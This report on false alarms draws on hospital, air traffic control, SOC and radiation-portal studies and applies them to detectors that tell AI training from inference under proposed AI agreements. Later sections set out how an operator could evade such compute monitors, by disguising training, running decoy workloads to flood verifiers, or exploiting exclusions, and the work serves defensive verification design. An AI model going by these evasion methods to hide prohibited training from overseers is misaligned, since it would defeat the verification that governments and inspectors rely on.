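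Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy when true and false alarms look alike. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms misses three-quarters of the true ones. If a check costs *c* and a missed attack costs *L*, answering an alarm is worthwhile when precision (the share of alarms that are true) × *L* is greater than *c*. This calculation is the same for every alarm that looks the same, so it makes sense to answer all of them or none. Matching makes more sense when people can tell which alarms are more likely to be true, as they often can outside the laboratory.

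Much of the evidence from real workplaces comes from hospitals, because bedside monitors produce so many alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days in five intensive care units with a total of 77 beds. About 380,000 of them made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Specialists reviewed 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. These figures don't measure how staff responded to the alarms.

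For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They measured how long a nurse took to look in on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They also counted how many alarms requiring no action the patient's monitor had raised in the two hours before.

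| Unneeded alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more unnecessary alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The slowest responses may matter most for a safety system, and an average would not show this change in them.

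Distrust or lack of time could explain these results. Very sick patients may set off more alarms and need more care, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload. The highest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms. An alarm that needs no action may still be correct. On the ward, 39% of alarms for clinical conditions correctly reflected the patient's condition, but only 1% required any action.

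Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) repeated the work on a larger scale in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. They filmed 38 nurses with 100 patients and recorded 11,745 alarms (HealthDay, *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time*, 2017). This time the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how long nurses took to respond, which weakens the earlier result. Nurses took more than ten minutes to respond on average, but they responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute. Bonafide told reporters that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would be important (Fierce Healthcare, *Alarm fatigue*). Two nursing researchers, Sowan and Reed, were less reassured and called the overall response times "astonishing" for a leading hospital.

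Emergency department staff are similarly selective. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds, but took 132 seconds to confirm half of the less severe ones. The median time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour when alarms were severe, and for every five extra when they were less severe. These times record when staff pressed a button on the monitor, so they don't show whether anybody examined the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false.

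Air traffic control provides a stronger counterexample. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for a "cry wolf" effect in nearly 500 alerts that warned of aircraft coming too close. A little under half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no sign that they left true ones unanswered or responded later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

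This counts against the idea, which Axelsson took from older industrial research, that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half its alerts are false. But the controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge the danger themselves. A SOC analyst often knows little about a suspicious login until he investigates it, and someone reviewing power readings from a distant data centre might know even less. Distrust is probably most dangerous where the alarm is people's main source of information.

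### Rare targets and long shifts

Even someone who trusts the alarm and has plenty of time may overlook a rare target. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had grown used to finding nothing and stopped searching sooner.

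The experiment involved no detector and no false alarms, so distrust of an alarm can't explain the result. It suggests that analysts could investigate every alert and still miss some real attacks. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacks, and reviewers miss 30% of the real cases among its alerts. The system then catches only 63% of attacks. The 30% is only an illustration, because reading logs differs from searching pictures. Real attacks are also much rarer than one in a hundred in many SOC queues, and the curve from Wolfe's experiment may not hold in that range.

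There is less evidence on loss of vigilance in this kind of work. HealthDay reports that the nurses in the 2017 study responded more slowly towards the end of the workday, as we would expect if they had become less vigilant. But they may have had good reasons to wait, since tasks may pile up during a shift and nurses get to know their patients. A convincing test would give people the same alerts at different hours with the same workload.

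### Right answers without good reasons

In April 2025, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese tested twelve full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking countries (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases that had occurred at their own workplace a few weeks earlier, using their usual tools. For each case, they had to decide whether it was a real threat or a false alarm and explain why. Nobody told them that two were real threats and four were false alarms.

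The analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), counting skipped cases as wrong. Anyone who dismissed all six cases without reading them would have scored 67%. The analysts correctly dismissed 41 of 48 false alarms (85%) and recognised 19 of 24 real threats (79%). Three analysts misjudged a computer's attempt to contact a criminal server, although the system had already blocked the connection.

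Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers set off alerts on harmless traffic. Eleven analysts rightly called it a false alarm, but only one gave the right reason. Some said that the activity felt normal. Others copied the name of the alert or wrote that the security software had stopped the threat, which would be true of many other alerts. Explanations were no better when analysts were more confident or more experienced. Several analysts complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the asset database, so they seem to have had trouble finding it in time.

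Intuition about what is normal may be a sensible way to handle routine alerts, but it gives little protection against someone who deliberately imitates normal activity. It is also hard for others to check, since skilled people can't always put into words what they have noticed. Under an arms-control agreement, a reviewer who dismissed an alert or accused another party would have to give reasons that a sceptical government could examine.

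The experiment measured how well 12 analysts at one SOC judged a handful of alerts in about five minutes each. It did not test alert fatigue, because all the analysts had the same cases and the same time. A third of the cases were real threats, a far larger share than successful attacks make up in an ordinary queue. The results therefore don't show how well the analysts would judge an alert after many false alarms in one day.

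### From accidental noise to deliberate noise

None of these studies included an adversary who caused false alarms on purpose, and no published experiment seems to have exposed real analysts to a deliberate flood and counted the attacks they missed. Huang and Zhu tested their attention-managing software only on simulated operators, and the tests with forged Snort alerts involved no analysts. Any claim about how people would cope with a deliberate flood therefore combines evidence about machines with evidence about people who faced accidental false alarms.

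Ordinary workloads are most useful for estimating how much of analysts' time a flood would take up and how it would affect their queue, since an alert that takes five minutes to dismiss takes five minutes whether a faulty sensor or an attacker caused it. An attacker can also concentrate the alerts at night or during a holiday, when attacks appear to take longer to discover, based on Yang and colleagues' figures.

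The effect of distrust is harder to predict. People who think an alarm is faulty may ignore it, as the guards at the gallery in Athens did. If they suspect that somebody is setting it off on purpose, they may take it more seriously. The hospital studies can't show how people respond to deliberate false alarms, because the false alarms in them weren't deliberate. A test would have to compare reviewers who know that a flood of alerts may be deliberate with reviewers who see the same alerts without knowing this.

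Studies of accidental false alarms may overstate how well people can cope with deliberate ones. Nurses reached critical alarms quickly because they could usually tell which alarms mattered, and a false alarm caused by a loose sensor isn't designed to resemble a heart attack. Patton and colleagues, however, could trigger nearly any alert in Snort, including those for serious attacks. If an attacker can make false alarms look as urgent as true ones, people can no longer cope by ignoring the unimportant ones. They have to investigate more alerts or accept that they will miss some attacks.

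## What can set off a monitor of AI computing, and how many alerts follow

Several proposed AI agreements would restrict training large models but allow inference, or running a finished model. Training and inference use the same chips, so a verifier needs a detector that can tell them apart, preferably without reading the operator's code or data. In 2026 researchers described three such detectors. One takes readings inside the chip, another on the cables that supply it, and the third at the facility's power input. They tested the first two on real hardware and the third on simulated power data.

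### How training differs from inference

Training a language model means repeating the same three-part step many times. In the forward pass, the chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of text. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, they work out how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. The optimiser update then changes the parameters. Inference needs only forward passes.

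Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, as training does. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Prefill should therefore cause more false alarms than decode.

When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute and then exchange results before the next step. Their power use is high while they compute and drops while they communicate, in a cycle that takes about a second. Inference has no shared cycle, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

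### Detectors at the chip, the board and the facility

Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to 166 statistics from each 30-second window. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

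They also report a precision of 97%, but 62% of their runs were training. If only one window in a thousand were training, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 3%. An operator who controls the software could also feed the detector false readings, so the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware to report the true ones.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, at about ten million readings a second, of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their random forest sorted 97% of the recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work, even for models they had not used to fit it. The optimiser update was the clearest sign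 of training. Memory speed limits the update, so the current dips and its frequency pattern changes.

The exact false-alarm rate can't be calculated from an accuracy of 97%, but it was at most 7% or 8%. That would be the rate if every error had been a false alarm, since 420 of the recordings contained no training.

A verifier may have to work with a single meter at the facility's power input. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that looks there for the one-second cycle of training. The speed of this cycle drifts, because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others, and a search at a fixed frequency then loses track of it. Their detector follows the drift in four steps:

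1. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
3. It looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score: score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves up or down) ÷ number of frames.
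4. It raises an alert if the score is above the threshold.

A steady or slowly drifting rhythm scores high because the path can follow it. Inference scores low because no frequency stays strong for long; one simulated inference window scored 0.73, against a threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated inference windows raised an alert. At that threshold, the detector flagged 96% to 100% of training windows, depending on how much the cycle drifted. The meter needs only to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

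| Measuring point | Data | Window | Result | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip (Rahman and Tajdari) | Real runs on nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once | 30 seconds | 98.9% of training flagged | 3.06% |
| Cables to the chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Real recordings from one chip | 5 seconds | 97% sorted correctly | At most 7–8% |
| Facility power input (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated | 5 minutes | At least 96% of training flagged | 1%, by choice of threshold |

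These false-alarm rates are a poor guide to those in a working data centre. The 1% in the table holds only if real inference resembles the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from earlier work based on published measurements, but they built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real power readings. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate comes from real chips, but it depends on which harmless workloads they ran. They note that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is presumably much of what a large data centre does.

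All three teams also tried to disguise training. Most disguises failed or made training much more expensive, but some reduced detection considerably. For example, Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises when it had not been trained on examples of them.

### Harmless work with the rhythm of training

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that do not train a model.

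| Load | How they simulated it |
|---|---|
| Full training steps, with every update thrown away | Exactly like training |
| Working out the changes to the parameters without making them | Like training, but with a much shallower dip in power between computations |
| A non-AI program with a similar cycle | Like training, but with more gradual rises and falls |
| A power controller that keeps switching between two levels | A regular wave with 0.4 cycles a second |
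| Inference requests that arrive in waves | Inference whose power swings up and down by half, 0.9 times a second |

For this test, the researchers gave the verifier three decision rules that used several features of the power readings, not just the frequency-tracking score. Each rule had a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary inference. Every rule classified all five loads as training in at least 97% of windows. The researchers concluded that an alert shows that a "training-shaped schedule" is running, not that anyone is training a model.

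Part of this result was inevitable, because the first load was the same simulation as training and the detector had to treat them the same way. The next two loads were small variations on it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real programs draw power in this pattern. The conclusion still holds, because no analysis of power readings can distinguish two workloads that produce the same readings.

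A more detailed sensor wouldn't necessarily help. The probe that measures the H200's supply current picks up the optimiser update, but a chip that discards its updates still computes them first. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded such a run on an H200. His detector flags anything that differs from the work an operator has declared, and it flagged every window of the run.

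Kimpson and colleagues name several ordinary activities that could set off the facility detector:

- servers that do nothing but prefill, under steady demand
- large batches of inference that nobody is waiting for, such as a bulk evaluation of a model
- a program that sends inference requests at regular intervals
- non-AI programs that alternate between heavy and light computation
- the chips' own power management
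- fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or small training runs that the agreement permits

On a real Nvidia A100 chip, they observed that power management caused a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varied. This effect should matter less in a large facility. The controllers on separate chips don't act in step, so their combined fluctuation grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, whereas the training cycle grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the controllers' fluctuation would be 100 times weaker relative to training than it is on one chip.

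Permitted fine-tuning is a harder problem. Like a benign trigger in a SOC, it is exactly what the detector is designed to catch, so the verifier needs to know what the agreement permits the facility to do and how large the run is. The rhythm of the power readings doesn't reveal the size of a run.

A simple limit on one reading from inside the chip would also flag a lot of inference. Rahman and Tajdari calculated how many arithmetic operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. Of the 286 non-training set-ups they tried on an H100, another Nvidia chip, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill matched training almost exactly, while decode did not. The 35% figure is not their detector's false-alarm rate, because the detector also uses changes in readings over time.

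### A detector that flagged every prompt

Kimpson also found a case in which an effort to catch disguised training produced false alarms. He used Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings to refit two versions of their detector. He fitted the ordinary version to recordings of undisguised work, and the hardened version to those plus 680 recordings in which Gargiulo and Kulp had tried to make training look like inference. He then applied both to his own recordings from an H200 running a small language model.

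| Windows from Kimpson's chip | Flagged by ordinary version | Flagged by hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Declared decode and prefill together | 0.4% | 16.7% |
| Training hidden beside inference, hardest run | 0% | 100% |

The hardened version caught hidden training that the ordinary version missed completely, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was openly processing prompts (prefill). Overall, it flagged only 16.7% of declared windows, because there were five times as many decode windows as prefill windows. That was low enough to pass Kimpson's preliminary check, which allowed the detector to flag up to 20% of declared work. In a facility with separate servers for prefill, those servers could set off the alarm all day. With five-second windows, each of their chips would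 produce 17,280 alerts a day.

This result seems odd, because Gargiulo and Kulp had used prefill-style passes as their examples of inference. A possible explanation is that several of their disguises consisted largely of such passes, with real training steps in between. Those recordings were labelled "training", so the hardened detector may have learned to treat the passes themselves as a sign of training. Nobody has tested this explanation.

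The evidence comes from a single run of about 14 minutes, with one small model on one chip. The original detector might have done better, because Kimpson's refitted version was less accurate (91% instead of 97% on the original recordings) and the two sets of recordings differ in sampling rate and filtering. But anyone who hardens a detector against evasion should test it afterwards on each kind of permitted work separately, since an average over all of them can hide a workload that always triggers an alert.

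### An invented example with 1,000 facilities

Suppose a verifier watches 1,000 facilities with a detector that judges five-minute windows, flags 96% of training windows and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two rates come from the simulated facility detector, and the rest of the example is invented.

Each facility produces 288 windows a day, so the detector makes 288,000 judgements a day. If nobody is training, about 2,880 of these judgements are false alerts. At half an hour per alert, dismissing them takes 1,440 hours a day, so the verifier needs 180 analysts working eight hours a day with no days off.

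Suppose one facility trains secretly around the clock. The detector flags about 276 of its windows, and about 9% of all alerts are true. That share is much higher than in many SOCs because the violation triggers an alert nearly every five minutes all day. A one-hour secret run would produce only 11 or 12 true alerts.

Then 50 other facilities start running decoy workloads all day, and the detector flags every one of their windows, adding 14,400 alerts. Fewer than 2% of alerts are now true, and the verifier needs nearly 1,100 analysts.

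A better detector would help much less than one might expect:

| | Precision at a 1% false-alarm rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 9% | 49% |
| Decoys at 50 facilities | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The calculation assumes that the detector still flags 96% of training windows at the lower false-alarm rate, which is optimistic. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth removes most of the false alarms from ordinary inference, so the share of alerts that are true rises more than fivefold. With decoys, that share barely improves, because the false-alarm rate covers only ordinary inference.

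The 1% false-alert rate is uncertain because Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold for their main tests using only 200 simulated inference windows, two of which it flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. In the example, that would mean roughly 860 to 10,400 false alerts a day, requiring 54 to 650 analysts to handle them, even if nobody runs decoys.

The example also treats every alert as separate work, although windows from the same facility are not independent. If something at a facility sets off the detector at noon, it will probably do so again at 12:05. An analyst who has explained the first alert may be able to dismiss the rest quickly, so the verifier can group alerts by facility. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines a day's windows into one decision.

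The average doesn't show how alerts are distributed among facilities. If the 1% were spread at random, nearly every facility would have a few false alerts a day, and one with 276 would stand out immediately. But the same average could come from ten facilities with prefill servers that set off the alarm all day and 990 that never do. The secret facility would then look much like those ten. With 50 decoys, it would be one of at least 51 facilities with almost constant alerts, so grouping would save much reading but would not show which facility to inspect.

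### What decoys cost and whether they are worth it

The simplest decoy is a real training step whose result the operator throws away. It takes as much chip time as the training it imitates. If each facility in the example had 10,000 chips and ran the decoy on all of them, it would use 240,000 chip-hours a day to produce 288 alerts, or about 830 chip-hours per alert. If an analyst spent half an hour on each alert, the operator would use about 1,700 chip-hours to waste one hour of the analyst's time.

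The decoy probably doesn't need the whole facility. In one simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, training set off the detector every time even when it made up only half of the metered load. In another, the detector caught every run even when the main training job accounted for a fifth of the peak power, although smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. If a decoy also worked with a fifth of the chips, the chip-hours needed per alert would fall to about 170.

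Even then, a flood of useless work takes more chips than disguising the secret run. Of the effective disguises that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the one that added the least computation needed 93% more to train a small model equally well. If that held for a large model, a facility that trained on 10,000 chips would need about 9,300 more to finish in the same time. Decoys on a fifth of the chips at 50 facilities of that size would occupy 100,000 chips, more than ten times the number needed for the disguise.

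A decoy could also do useful work. An operator with a lot of inference to run could send the requests in waves about a second apart, as in the fifth simulated load. The average power in that simulation was the same as for ordinary inference, so the operator might lose little output. There might even be a plausible business reason for the schedule. This kind of decoy seems the most dangerous for a verifier, because the operator may give up little to run it and it is hard to call a violation. Nobody has measured how much output such a schedule would lose on real servers, or whether their power use would swing sharply enough to trigger an alert.

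Detectors that can spot very brief training may also be easier to trigger. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to catch optimiser updates that took up only about 1% of a five-second recording. The rule looks for a short, deep, mostly low-frequency dip in the current. They set it so that none of their inference and non-AI recordings triggered it, but it raised some false alarms on held-back recordings. None of the recorded workloads was designed to imitate the dip. Judging by how the rule works, a harmless program that could imitate it might need only about 1% of the chip's time to keep the alarm on, but no experiment has tested this.

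Kimpson and colleagues left deliberate decoys out of their adversarial tests, reasoning that an operator gains nothing by producing evidence of the activity he is trying to hide. This is a good argument for a single facility if the verifier can follow up every alert, but it is weaker when one government controls many facilities and the verifier has a limited number of inspectors. The government can then run decoys at sites with nothing to hide, so that inspectors are less likely to follow up an alert from the secret site. The argument also doesn't apply to an operator who wants to discredit the monitor rather than hide something.

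Another proposal depends even more on alerts being easy to follow up. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that cloud providers compare each computing job with three thresholds, for total computation, computation per second and the rate of data exchange between servers. Providers would classify a job as training if it exceeds all three, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two, in which case it may need further inspection. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect some harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one, and they assume the extra inspections will be manageable because fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. They present no measurements, so it isn't clear how many jobs their rule would flag. Even so few providers could run thousands of large inference jobs and scientific simulations that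 exceed at least one threshold.

They also argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job and never reduce the computation it needs, so large training runs can't slip below the thresholds. Even if this is right, it makes false alarms easier to cause, because someone only has to add enough activity to a job to cross one threshold.

To find out how serious the problem is, researchers would have to meter real data centres that do no training and count the alerts from each kind of permitted work. They would then have to run decoys and measure how much useful output the facility loses. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but they did not yet have the equipment when they published.

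## Setting thresholds when the monitored party can cause false alarms

### The standard rule

A verifier who has to choose a threshold can start from what each kind of mistake costs. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time and may annoy an innocent operator, while a miss may let somebody train a prohibited model. If *p* is the base rate, decision theory gives this rule: flag an observation when

(chance of seeing it during a violation ÷ chance of seeing it during harmless activity) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

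The left side, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours a violation. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that the observation is a violation. Flagging is worthwhile when those odds exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

The rarer violations are, the stronger the evidence has to be. If one window in 1,000 contains training and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence must favour training by 999 to 1. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, 10 to 1 is enough.

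The likelihood ratio of an alert from a yes-or-no detector is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The simulated facility detector flags 96% of training windows and 1% of inference windows, so its alerts have a ratio of 96. In the hypothetical network of 1,000 facilities, one of which trains secretly, the odds that an alert is true are 96 to 999, or about 1 to 10. Opening an alert is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

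The harm from missed detections and false alarms is hard to estimate. Nobody knows how much harm five minutes of undetected training would do, and the harm from a false alarm depends on how busy the analysts are. Once their queue is full, every false alert they open also keeps them from opening another that might be real.

Many designers avoid the problem by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate and looking for the highest detection rate it allows. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test of this kind also puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Kimpson and colleagues approximated that test to see how much their detector could improve. The approximation caught every simulated training window at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their detector came within four percentage points of it. But the approximation requires the exact average power spectra of training and inference, which a verifier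 at a real facility would not know.

### Why the rule breaks down

To apply the rule, a verifier has to measure how often harmless activity produces each score. The measurements stay accurate if harmless activity stays the same, but an operator can change it at will by running decoy workloads. When 50 of the 1,000 facilities run decoys all day, the detector flags about 6% of harmless windows instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio of an alert falls from 96 to 16, even though neither the detector nor the secret training has changed, and opening an alert is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 62 times as bad as a false alarm. A verifier who applies the rule to the new figures may stop opening alerts, as the operator intended. The base rate may then rise too, because an operator has more reason to cheat after seeing that nobody answers alerts.

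Raising the threshold helps only if decoys score lower than real violations. Suppose they score exactly like training, and the verifier raises the threshold until the detector flags 48% of training windows instead of 96%. The secret facility now causes 138 true alerts a day instead of 276. The 50 decoy facilities cause about 6,900 false ones, and ordinary inference causes hardly any. Precision rises from 1.6% to 2%, which is the secret facility's share of the 51 facilities that score like training. Raising the threshold further cannot improve precision, and the verifier has already lost half of the true alerts.

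Crude decoys might score lower than real training, in which case a threshold between the two would remove most of them. But decoys could also score higher, because the facility detector subtracts points for drift in the rhythm of the power readings, and a program that sends requests at fixed intervals can drift less than real training. The operator can also lower the secret run's score. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, varying the amount of work in each training step hid up to 73% of five-minute windows from the detector. If an operator combined this disguise with steady decoys, raising the threshold would stop the detector from flagging the secret run before it stopped flagging the decoys.

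### Natural radioactivity at ports

Customs officers have a milder version of this problem. At ports and border crossings, they check vehicles for smuggled nuclear material using radiation portal monitors, which are large drive-through detectors. A vehicle that sets off the alarm goes to a second, slower inspection.

Geelhood, Ely and colleagues (2003), in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, distinguish random false alarms from systematic ones. Background radiation fluctuates, so a reading will sometimes exceed the threshold by chance. A threshold three standard deviations above the background keeps such alarms below 0.1%, and they are unlikely to recur at the second inspection. Systematic alarms can recur every time. Cargo such as granite and ceramic tiles is naturally slightly radioactive, and several tons of it can set off the alarm, as can a driver recently treated with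 a radioactive substance. Systematic alarms outnumber random ones, and a second measurement of the same kind doesn't eliminate them.

A higher threshold would let more of the granite through without an alarm, but Geelhood and colleagues warn that it lowers the detection rate for every vehicle. This is partly because a large truck shields the detector from radiation coming off the road, so the reading drops when the truck drives in. A weak source inside may only bring the reading back towards its usual level, and simple monitors that ignore the drop will miss it.

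A stronger signal isn't necessarily more suspicious. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2016 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2017) covers 88.7 million scans from monitors that the United States helped install abroad. The monitors raised an alarm in 0.86% of scans overall, but in 1.57% at seaports, where bulk cargo is common, and 0.08% at airports. According to the report, a patient recently treated with radioactive material can give off orders of magnitude more gamma radiation than some of the sources the monitors are meant to detect. Ranking alarms by strength would therefore put some harmless patients at the top of the list.

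American officials found a better solution by using a second property of the radiation, its energy. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium emit a larger share of low-energy gamma rays than natural material does, so a monitor can tell them apart by comparing energy bands. *The Use of Energy Windowing to Discriminate SNM from NORM* notes that several manufacturers already offered this method. From April 2014, the customs service gave the comparison more weight and adjusted each monitor to the cargo that passes through it. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings. This eliminated over 230,000 alarms and saved 57,000 hours of work a year, or about 15 minutes per alarm.

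The laboratory that developed the new settings also announced that the monitors had become better at detecting real threats, but gave no figures. According to *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, upgraded monitors at some busy ports still raised so many nuisance alarms that officers couldn't work elsewhere between alarms. Officials later told GAO that replacement monitors had caused more nuisance alarms in tests than they had planned for, HSToday reported.

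The new settings worked because the monitor can measure a difference between harmless cargo and weapons material, and granite doesn't adapt to resemble plutonium. A decoy that discards its training updates may not differ measurably from real training, so a verifier needs information about what the chips are computing and why.

### How exceptions pile up

A verifier who has no better measurement could make an exception for each harmless cause of alarms. Kimpson and colleagues suggest listing the frequencies that each facility's own equipment produces and ignoring signals that match them, much as physicists looking for gravitational waves discard signals that match known interference from their instruments. But they point out that an operator who knows the list could shift the rhythm of his training to one of those frequencies.

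Security teams routinely make such exceptions, or exclusions. For instance, one detection rule looks for programs that read the part of Windows' memory that may contain passwords. After some false alarms, a maintainer changed the rule to ignore the Windows program taskhostw.exe.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules with contributors from many organisations. The study covers 8,234 revisions of 2,355 rules. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed at least once, 481 ignored more at the end than at the start, and 37 ignored less.

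About 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. When maintainers did remove one, they did so within six months more than half the time. They were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one in the collection for a particular kind of attack, but with just 71 such exclusions, the study could have missed a modest difference.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer a plausible explanation, but they did not test it. People usually review a rule because it has raised an alert. An exclusion prevents the alerts that would have prompted a review, so the rule seems to be working well.

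One rule in the collection raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component used for making backups, because ransomware often does this just before it encrypts files. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule over the years. They replaced three with differently spelled versions of the same exclusions, and the other 24 are still in force. In October 2022 they excluded every program in the two standard folders for installed software, and both folders were still excluded three and a half years later. They had added a comment asking users to replace the folders with the exact programs they needed to exclude.

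Many exclusions are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could match 64% of the file names and locations they list just by choosing what to call a file or where to put it. The rules are public, so the attacker can look up which name to use. The study contains no evidence that anyone has exploited the exclusions this way.

It also doesn't show how companies manage exclusions on their own networks, where they may remove them more or less often. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran identified exclusions with a program and checked it against 120 revisions that one of them had labelled by hand, though he couldn't decide about 27. Of the 58 revisions that the program had counted as adding exclusions and he could decide, he agreed with the program on 48. The program also misses some changes that make a rule less sensitive, such as replacing two named programs with a whole folder, so the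 true imbalance may be larger than 5.4 to 1.

The false alarms behind these exclusions were presumably accidental, but an attacker could cause similar ones on purpose, as in the "target conditioning" that Patton and colleagues described. Under an AI agreement, an operator could process prompts in a pattern that sets off the detector until the verifier excludes that pattern, then train a model in the same pattern a year later. Giving each exclusion an expiry date, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend, would at least make the verifier reconsider it.

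### A detector that knows only the declared work

Instead of collecting exceptions, a verifier could require the operator to declare all the work a chip does and treat everything else as suspicious. A decoy would then be a breach if the operator had not declared it, whatever it computed. The detector that Kimpson tested on a single H200 chip suits such an agreement. It works in four steps:

1. The verifier clamps a current probe to the chip's supply cables and records the chip during each kind of declared work. In the test these were decode (generating text), prefill (processing prompts) and idling. A program cuts the recordings into five-second windows and describes each by 25 numbers, such as how the current fluctuates at different frequencies.
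2. The verifier fits an isolation forest to these windows. This method splits the data at random, over and over. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits is unlike the others and gets a high score.
3. The verifier sets the threshold on separate recordings of declared work, so that 5% of their windows score above it. Kimpson used decode and idling for this.
4. The monitor then scores a new window every second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends the alarm after five in a row that don't.

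The detector needs no examples of training. Kimpson calls the recordings from the first and third steps together the reference.

With a complete reference, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete training episodes, each lasting five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, though for 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

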